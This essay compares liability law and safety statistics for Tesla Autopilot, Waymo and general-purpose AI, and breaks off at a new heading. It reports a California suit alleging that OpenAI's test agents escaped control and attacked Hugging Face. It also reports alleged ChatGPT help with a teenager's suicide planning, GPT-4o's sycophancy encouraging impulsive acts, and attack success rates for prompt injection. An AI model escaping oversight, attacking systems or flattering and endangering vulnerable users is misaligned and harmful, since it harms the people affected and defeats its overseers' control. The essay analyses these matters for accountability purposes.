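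Courts may soon have to judge whether warnings and usage policies move responsibility to the user. In one 2026 lawsuit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In a second suit that year, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

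### The crash on Card Sound Road

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury weighed a carmaker's warnings. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

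McGee admitted fault almost at once, telling the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He later accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He knew the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to stop at stop signs. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding its speed.

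But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or use its emergency brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert.

Tesla also had a record of McGee's misuse of Autopilot. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. After these lockouts, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on his final trip. His behaviour was therefore foreseeable, but Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

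### Why the warnings did not end the case

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case without a trial, arguing that it had no duty to warn drivers of a danger as obvious as not watching the road. In June 2025 Bloom ruled that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that a jury could find this was not obvious. She pointed to Autopilot's name and to Musk's claims that the system was safer than a human driver. It didn't matter whether McGee had heard those claims, because the test is what an ordinary consumer would have known.

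Bloom then looked at how Tesla had delivered its warnings. Messages on the display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not that they could be hurt or killed if they didn't. She considered these messages "more akin to instructions than warnings". The manual did mention death, but McGee had never read it, which would normally have defeated the claim. However, the plaintiffs had evidence that the manual was hard to reach on the touchscreen, and a jury could still hold Tesla responsible if its design had kept McGee from reading the warnings.

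Users who read "AI can make mistakes" in a chatbot learn that errors happen, but not that acting on a wrong answer about medicine could kill them. Under the test Bloom applied, a warning should mention the serious consequences and reach the people likely to need it. Other states have their own rules, and courts have not settled how far product law covers a chatbot's answers.

Bloom also dismissed the claim that Tesla had built this particular car incorrectly, because there was no evidence for it. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed too, because Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. A bystander can therefore find it hard to sue over an advertisement that misled the driver.

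Bystanders can strongly object to the argument that warnings move responsibility to the user, because nobody warned them and they never agreed to anything. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was outside the car.

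### A third of the blame and most of a $243 million award

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the harm to the victims and their families at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and which made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.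 The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, listed the appeal as pending in summer 2026 on its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The table shows what Tesla would pay, in millions of dollars, under the main possible outcomes. The figures come from the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla.

| Possible result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
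|---|---|---|---|
| The award stands | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Tesla wins on liability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows the $200 million award. The Chamber wants the cap applied only to the part Tesla owes.

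### Tesla's case on appeal

Tesla has a serious argument that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding, holding down the accelerator and looking at the floor. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" The plaintiffs' experts conceded some of this. One of them, Missy Cummings, whose essay compares self-driving cars with AI, testified that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

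The plaintiffs wanted three design changes: a map-based limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to watch the driver, and braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla replied that the experts had not identified any 2019 car with all three. The Chamber added that braking for objects beside the road would cause more false alarms.

These points are much stronger against the braking proposal than against the other two. General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a driver-facing camera and a map that restricted it to approved highways. After investigating the 2016 Williston crash, the NTSB had also told Tesla to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. It's less clear that these changes would have prevented this crash. McGee could still have sped and dropped his phone, although he might have watched the road if he hadn't expected the car to help him.

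Tesla's best argument against the punitive damages is *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, which arose from the 2019 Delray Beach crash. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in that case. It found that Autopilot was state of the art and complied with industry standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because she had more evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to $200 million in punitive damages when the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

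Tesla's warnings helped it in *Banner* but did not protect it from losing in *Benavides*, though the Eleventh Circuit could still change the *Benavides* result. Other cases end without a public verdict. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 California crash that killed the driver of a Model S when it hit a fire truck. The judge had let a claim go forward that Tesla misled buyers with the Autopilot name and Musk's statements, but the settlement is confidential and no jury decided whether the claim was true.

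### California's case against the Autopilot name

A regulator can act on misleading marketing without waiting for a crash or proving what a particular driver believed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 it found that Tesla's use of them broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

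The decision adopted the findings of an administrative law judge, who had said Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". According to Electrek (2026), Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. Electrek called the argument brazen, but a company may reasonably complain when a regulator objects to something it has long tolerated. Still, the delay doesn't show that the names were clear.

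The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to change how it used "Autopilot". In February 2026, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had made the change and would not face a suspension.

The DMV's case changed Tesla's marketing, which a warning in the manual could not do. But the case came more than a decade after Tesla adopted the name, Tesla lost no days of sales, and the outcome did not change what the cars could do. Buyers' own lawsuits face an obstacle that the DMV's case did not. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* describes Tesla's argument that buyers can't sue as a group without proof that they all saw the disputed statement on its website.

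### Terms of use as a defence: *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI released the model without adequate safety testing.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that it caused Adam's death and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and its rules prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. The family's lawyer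 replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

The allegations and the defence are both pleadings, which a court has to test against the evidence. If the chats show repeated referrals to a crisis line, they could greatly help OpenAI argue that it did not cause the death. The referrals would also be evidence that its system could detect a crisis. If the system did so 100 times, OpenAI had enough opportunities to stop the conversation or alert someone.

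The argument that the user broke the terms is weaker. OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents and that some users would be suicidal, which is why it had rules about both. A rule against self-harm also does little for people who are already suicidal, since they are the least able to follow it. In California a minor can generally cancel a contract, so a court may not hold a 16-year-old to the terms.

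After Adam's death, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The acknowledgement doesn't prove that the company knew this before he died, although documents from the case might.

Judges already cite cases from one field in the other. In *Benavides*, Bloom cited *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death after he used a chatbot, for the rule that a user who knows a product's risks may be unable to blame a missing warning. That rule helps developers, but the judge in *Garcia* also allowed product-liability claims over the chatbot to proceed, which helps families. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, with claims that often resemble earlier ones against Meta.

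### California's suit over OpenAI's agents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over events with no user to blame. The state's main example is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

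The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. It says the company promised secure test environments and robust monitoring but broke its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but publicly disclosed only 27.

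No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. It has said that the July incident did not affect customer data, and that it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring. Those changes are not an admission that the earlier precautions were unlawful.

A company's warnings can be used as evidence against it. In its complaint, California cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the company could have predicted one. Tesla had a similar problem with its manual, which showed that it knew Autosteer was unsuitable for roads like Card Sound Road. Publishing a weakness may help a maker defend itself against a customer who ignored the warning, but in a case brought by someone who was not a customer, it mostly proves that the maker knew about the weakness.

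This could discourage companies from publishing what they know. A court can limit the problem by asking what the company did after it identified the risk, so that a company that publishes a weakness and takes reasonable precautions is better off than one that stays quiet.

California wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of money OpenAI gained from them, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, but an order about how OpenAI tests its agents would probably matter more than the penalties.

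### Laws that put responsibility on the maker

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the person in the driver's seat immune from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the driving. The person must still take over after a proper request and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seatbelts. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

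The immunity does not cover Level 2, so as long as a company tells the driver to supervise, the driver remains responsible, however well the car drives. This gives the company some reason to keep telling drivers to supervise. But the Act also reserves certain terms for authorised vehicles and makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. These rules apply to Level 2 products, where this confusion causes the most trouble.

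The marketing rules would be easy to apply to AI. A law could forbid companies from calling a product a "lawyer" or a "doctor", or promising that an agent needs no supervision, unless they have evidence for the claim. Consumer law already forbids some of these unsupported claims. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a real lawyer.

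The immunity is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, because Britain will give it only after testing whether a car drives safely enough, and nobody has an equivalent test for everything such an agent might do. It could work for narrow tasks. For example, if a developer offers a mode in which an agent pays bills without asking for approval, a law could make the developer responsible for wrong payments made in that mode.

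Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, warnings alone can't make a defective product safe, and a maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either too hard to prove.

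The directive would also have treated the victims in *Benavides* differently, because it doesn't reduce a maker's liability to the victim when a defect and a third party's conduct both contribute to an injury. Angulo could have claimed all his compensation from Tesla, and Tesla could then have pursued McGee for McGee's share. Angulo would still have had to prove a defect, and EU law would not have given him $200 million in punitive damages.

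The directive applies most clearly to AI that causes physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help a client whose lawyer cited an invented case. It also excludes damage to data used for professional purposes, so it leaves out a company whose agent wiped its production database. And because it doesn't treat information itself as a product, courts will have to decide whether a dangerous chatbot answer is faulty software or just bad information.

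California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Carmakers rarely need that defence, but AI companies might as agents do more by themselves. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the user was partly at fault, among other defences, so the law wouldn't stop OpenAI from relying on its terms of use against the Raines.

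Of these laws, the EU directive would do the most to stop a warning from being a complete defence, and the British marketing rules would be the simplest to copy. AB 316 is useful mainly as a supplement to liability rules that already work.

### Does liability deter useful products?

The Chamber calls large verdicts an "innovation tax". It argues that the plaintiffs expected geofencing and driver monitoring only in cars that already had features like Autopilot, so Tesla could have reduced its risk by leaving Autopilot out. It also predicts that makers will respond by adding more warnings, which consumers will ignore.

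A good economic argument supports this. Suppose a feature prevents 100 deaths and causes five. The maker may have to pay damages for the five, but it earns nothing for preventing the 100 beyond what buyers pay for the car. If its liability is high enough, it may withdraw a feature that saves lives. The same could happen with a chatbot that helps many people recognise an illness and gives a few of them dangerous advice.

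But the objection applies mainly to harm that the maker could not reasonably have prevented. Under one of Florida's two tests for a defective design, a plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The maker is then liable for the deaths that a better design would have avoided, and it can keep the feature and change the design. The other test is based on what ordinary consumers expect, which is less predictable, although a company can influence those expectations through its advertising.

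If a warning were a complete defence, the maker would have little financial reason to make such changes. Suppose that fitting a million cars with a $20 driver-monitoring camera would prevent two crashes as costly as the one in Key Largo. The cameras would cost $20 million and prevent $258 million of harm. A maker protected by its warnings would save nothing in damages by fitting them, but one that had to pay a third of the compensation would save about $85 million, which is more than the cameras cost.

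In this example, having to pay compensation is enough to give the maker a reason to act. That supports Tesla's complaint about the size of the punitive award more than its complaint about being liable at all. A maker can estimate and insure against a share of real losses, but a jury that might add $200 million is much harder to plan for.

The Chamber would rather leave design choices to engineers and safety regulators. The regulators' slow response makes this position less persuasive. Tesla was free to ignore the NTSB's request to limit Autopilot, and the recall over driver engagement came more than four years after the crash.

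## Do good averages justify leaving a known failure in place?

A good average can justify releasing an imperfect product, but it doesn't by itself justify leaving a known failure in place, because the maker may be able to fix the failure and keep the benefit.

The best-known argument for early release concerns driverless cars. "We lost 35,200 lives on our roads last year," Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency NHTSA, told a symposium in 2016. He asked how many more people might die while the country waited for a perfect car. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, used a model to compare allowing driverless cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They concluded in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* that early release could save hundreds of thousands of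 lives over 30 years.

If the product is safer, delaying its release leads to more deaths. But Kalra and Groves's model compares releasing a car now with releasing it later, and a maker that knows what triggers a failure may be able to release the car now and stop it from operating in that condition. The cars they modelled drive themselves, so the result doesn't carry over to Level 2 systems.

### How an average hides a trigger

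Suppose cars crash five times per million miles without a system. With the system, they crash four times per million miles in 99% of their driving, and 25 times in the 1% where they meet a triggering condition, such as fog. The table compares this system with two ways of removing the failure. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Option | Crashes per million miles, no fog | Crashes per million miles, fog | Average |
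|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| System with the known failure | 4 | 25 | 4.21 |
| System that hands over to the driver in fog | 4 | 5 | 4.01 |
| System that copes with fog but brakes needlessly elsewhere | 4.3 | 5 | 4.31 |

The average for the system with the failure is (0.99 × 4) + (0.01 × 25) = 4.21, which is 16% better than having no system. A maker could truthfully advertise that improvement even though the system makes driving in fog five times as dangerous.

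To decide whether to leave the failure in, the maker has to compare the second row with the third. Over 100 million miles, the system with the failure crashes 421 times and the one that hands over crashes 401 times, so leaving the failure in adds 20 crashes.

A fix can also cause crashes. In the last row, needless braking raises the ordinary crash rate from 4 to 4.3, which makes the average worse than if the maker had left the failure alone. The fix stops being worthwhile once the ordinary rate passes about 4.2. Ford made this kind of argument for its 65 mph cut-off, and the argument could be right. To show that, Ford would need to compare the crashes caused by false braking with those caused by missed vehicles, not just report an overall crash rate for BlueCruise.

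The example leaves out that fog also makes crashes more likely for people driving without automation. A real comparison would need a separate human crash rate for fog.

### The 40% claim

When NHTSA closed its investigation of the Williston crash in January 2017, it reported that Tesla's crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation" (NHTSA, 2017), a statistic Tesla later used in its own defence. The agency had compared how many crashes per mile deployed an airbag in 43,781 cars before and after they received Autosteer. It noted in a footnote that the rates covered all miles, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot.

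Tesla cited the finding after another fatal Autopilot crash in March 2018. Within weeks, NHTSA called it a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology", Insurance Journal (2018) reported.

Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research company, had meanwhile asked NHTSA for the data. NHTSA refused, saying that releasing it would probably harm Tesla's competitive position, and handed it over in November 2018 only after the company sued. The company's analysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), found that the data included the exact mileage at installation for only 13% of the cars, and that the crash rate in those cars went up after installation.

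| Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Rate before | Crashes after | Million miles after | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 1.33 | 192 | 235.9 | 0.81 | −39% |
| 5,714 with complete data | 32 | 42.0 | 0.76 | 64 | 52.8 | 1.21 | +59% |

The large apparent fall in the crash rate came from missing mileage data. For 14,260 cars, Tesla had supplied an odometer reading from after Autosteer was installed but none from before. NHTSA counted 15 crashes before installation in these cars but no miles, which raised the "before" rate. For another 8,881 cars, NHTSA left out the miles driven between the last reading before installation and the first one after it, about 59 million in total. Splitting those miles evenly between "before" and "after" would by itself shrink the fall from 39% to about 21%.

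The reanalysis shows that the 40% figure had no sound basis, but it doesn't prove that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. Quality Control Systems declined to vouch for the data, in which, oddly, cars that drove further were less likely to crash. The 5,714 cars also weren't a random sample. Separate insurance research, which the company cites, found 13% fewer collision claims for Teslas with Autopilot enabled but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. NHTSA said it would review the findings and comment "as appropriate", according to Claims Journal (2019).

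Even if the 40% figure had been accurate, it would not have meant that the weakness NHTSA was investigating was fixed. A car could crash 40% less often overall and still never brake for a truck crossing its path.

### What Tesla's miles per crash measure

In 2026, Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised) and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, Electrek reported. The two groups also differ in their roads, vehicles and drivers, which may explain part of the eightfold difference.

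Road type alone can produce a large difference. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined Tesla's earlier reports on Autopilot. Drivers did about 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, compared with about 30% of their manual miles. Cars in a large US driving study crashed about twice as often per mile off freeways as on them. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect at all, and count each mile on a fast road as one unit of risk and each other mile as two:

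Autopilot: (0.93 × 1) + (0.07 × 2) = 1.07

Manual driving: (0.30 × 1) + (0.70 × 2) = 1.70

Autopilot would look 37% safer because of where people use it alone. Tesla's reports implied a crash rate 43% lower with Autopilot than with only active safety features, but the difference fell to 10% when Goodall adjusted for road type. The 10% figure is uncertain because the estimate of where people used Autopilot came from a study of only 28 vehicles. Tesla owners also tended to be in age groups that crash less, and adjusting for this raised the company's reported crash rates by 11%.

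The cars in the US average are also older. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* notes that, by Tesla's own account, their average age is more than 12 years. Many therefore lack automatic emergency braking. Even Teslas driven manually with active safety features off went about 855,000 miles between major collisions, according to figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). That is 30% further than the US average.

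The definition of a crash matters even more. In the study that Goodall used as a national baseline, airbags deployed 27 times per 100 million miles, while crashes serious enough to report to the police happened 668 times. Goodall could not compare Tesla's early figures with the general public's because the company had not made clear which crashes it counted. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla also changed its categories in 2021 and revised its past reports to match in January 2022. Tesla had previously separated manual driving with active safety features from manual driving without them, but the new categories separated only driving with Autopilot from driving without it.

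Above all, Tesla's figure measures the driver and the software together. If FSD misses a truck and the driver brakes in time, the trip adds to FSD's safe miles. Drivers may also switch the system off in bad weather, so the harder miles count as manual driving. Interconnects' *Tesla Autopilot's negligence and regulation* suggests auditing how many crashes drivers prevent by stepping in. Without that number, nobody can use the average to show that FSD drives better than a person, or that its drivers could safely be less attentive.

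Tesla has answered part of this criticism. Its *Article 39*, which supports requests for regulatory exemptions, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. It reports a major collision rate 40% to 69% lower with FSD, depending on the type of road. This comparison is much fairer because the cars are similar and differences in road type no longer distort the result. But Tesla did the analysis itself, and drivers still chose when to use FSD and corrected its mistakes.

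A breakdown by road type also doesn't isolate glare or fog, which can occur on any road. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode and the distances at which its sensors can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. The mileage would help the agency calculate FSD's overall crash rate, but not its crash rate in fog.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

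Insurers have compared cars of the same model with and without partial automation. IIHS (2024) described two such studies of Nissans and BMWs. In the first, its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, looked at insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, made no further difference.

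Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then examined crashes that police had recorded in 17 states. Rogues with ProPILOT had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 49% fewer for those that had only collision warning and automatic braking. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explained the extra benefit, because it was just as large on slow roads, where people rarely use ProPILOT. One likely cause was better headlights, which Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have, and the gap between the two groups was widest in the dark.

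IIHS's president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The cars studied were between five and 11 years old, so newer systems may do better. The researchers also didn't know whether a system was on when a car crashed, which makes a small benefit or harm hard to detect. Still, a maker that defends a known failure by pointing to lives saved has to show that the feature saves lives. These studies found no clear sign that partial automation does, while the benefit of emergency braking was clear.

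Carmakers usually sell automatic braking and partial automation together, which can hide a problem that *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls a risk subsidy. Suppose an older car crashes 5 times per million miles, a new car with automatic braking 4 times, and the same new car with partial automation switched on 4.5 times. The maker can say that its automated car crashes 10% less often than the older one, even though its customers would crash 11% less often if they left the automation off.

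### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis provide the best evidence that automation can greatly reduce crashes. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with any injury was 82% lower, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

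Waymo's comparison avoids most of the faults in Tesla's. Waymo uses human crash rates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its cars were hit or hit something on the road, whoever was at fault, and includes injuries to people outside the car. It raises the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

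The age of Waymo's cars explains little of the result. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from recent model years. The table gives some of Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury, broken down by type of crash.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
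|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Injury crashes fell in all of these groups, so Waymo has not improved its average by protecting passengers at the expense of pedestrians or cyclists. But the figures come from cities with almost no snow, aren't adjusted for the time of day, and cover too few miles to give a separate result for deaths. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles, and at that rate human drivers would cause only about four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Each type of crash can also include many triggering conditions, so a 93% improvement for pedestrians could hide a weakness around school buses, for example.

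Waymo doesn't treat a good average as enough. It says that fewer crashes show a benefit, but that before release it decides whether a version is "safe enough" through a separate process much like the one in ISO 21448.

### Small percentages of very large numbers

General-purpose AI systems also have failures that look tiny as a share of all use. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was around 1.2 million people a week.

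This figure measures how often the model encounters a triggering condition. It isn't a failure rate, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many of these people would have had the same thoughts without it, and some may have found help through it. In OpenAI's tests, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standard in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million wouldn't give a sound estimate of failures, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

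Suppose instead that the model responded dangerously to 1% of the people showing these signs. That would be 12,000 people a week, but only 0.0015% of all users, far too few to affect a general measure of quality or satisfaction. The developer would have to measure those conversations separately to notice the problem or tell whether a fix had worked. It would also need to know how similar people fare without a chatbot before claiming that the benefits outweigh the harm. Some would have called a friend or a crisis line, and others would have talked to nobody.

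Success rates for prompt injection are misleading for a different reason. A 1% chance per attempt grows to 63% over 100 attempts only if the attempts are independent, and real ones aren't. If 1% of attack designs work nearly every time, an attacker who repeats a bad design will keep failing, but one who finds a good design can use it on thousands of people until the developer blocks it. The average success rate is 1% whether or not the attempts are independent. It would be more useful to measure how long a determined attacker takes to find an attack that works and how many users it then reaches.

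No attack succeeded in the 72 scenarios of the auto mode tests. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, that result would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 4%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which good averages outweighed a specific doubt. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said it validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

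The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impression to set against several good scores. The company released the update and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

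The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. It then judged the resulting model partly by whether users liked it. Someone in a manic episode might be delighted when the model praised their plan to stop taking medication, and the trial would count that reaction in the model's favor.

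The testers had a suspicion but no diagnosis, so this was not a clear case of an accepted failure. A company also can't cancel every release that makes someone uneasy. But OpenAI could easily have tested the suspicion, for example by running both versions on a few hundred conversations in which the user was plainly wrong or unwell. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said that it would block a launch over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

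### What a sound average needs

The baseline has to be fair, and Waymo's comparison comes close because it matches the roads and areas. When the maker already knows about a failure, the baseline should also include the same product without that failure. For Ford, this means comparing BlueCruise as sold with both BlueCruise limited to 65 mph and cars that have no BlueCruise.

Readers need to know the denominator of a failure rate, which should be the number of occasions on which the product could fail. For Ford's cut-off, that is the number of stationary vehicles its cars approach at more than 65 mph. For an agent that works around restrictions, it is the number of restrictions the agent encounters.

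A maker also has to measure the results separately for each triggering condition, which can take a very long time in ordinary use. In the fog example, it would need 100 million miles of driving to observe 25 crashes, and most triggers are rarer than fog. Creating the condition on purpose, on a test track or in a simulated conversation, is much faster. Sometimes the maker doesn't need to measure at all, because the failure is part of the design, as with Ford's cut-off.

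Finally, anyone relying on an average should consider who bears the harm. In the two Ford crashes, the drivers of the stopped cars died, while the NTSB recorded only minor injuries to the Ford drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission report recommending that no category of road user face more risk, even if total harm falls. Applying this rule strictly could lead to many more deaths overall. They quote an example in which an automated car kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, so banning it would result in 900 more deaths.

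Interconnects raises the similar question of whether people would accept a system that caused a tenth as many deaths overall but twice as many deaths that a human driver would easily have prevented. If the only choice were between that system and human drivers, refusing the system would be hard to defend, since the people it saves matter as much as the people it kills. But if a human driver could easily have prevented a death, the maker may well be able to prevent it too, by adding a sensor or restricting where the system works. A maker that shifts risk onto outsiders should therefore have to show that it can't remove that risk at a reasonable cost. AI developers could start by reporting harm to their customers separately from harm to outsiders, such as the owners of websites that agents visit.

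## Where does the comparison between cars and general-purpose AI fail?

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because driving is one task and everyone measures it in miles. General-purpose AI has no fixed task and no agreed unit of use, so some remedies that depend on such measurements would not work for it. In other respects, AI developers have more control over their products than carmakers do.

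### No fixed task and no miles

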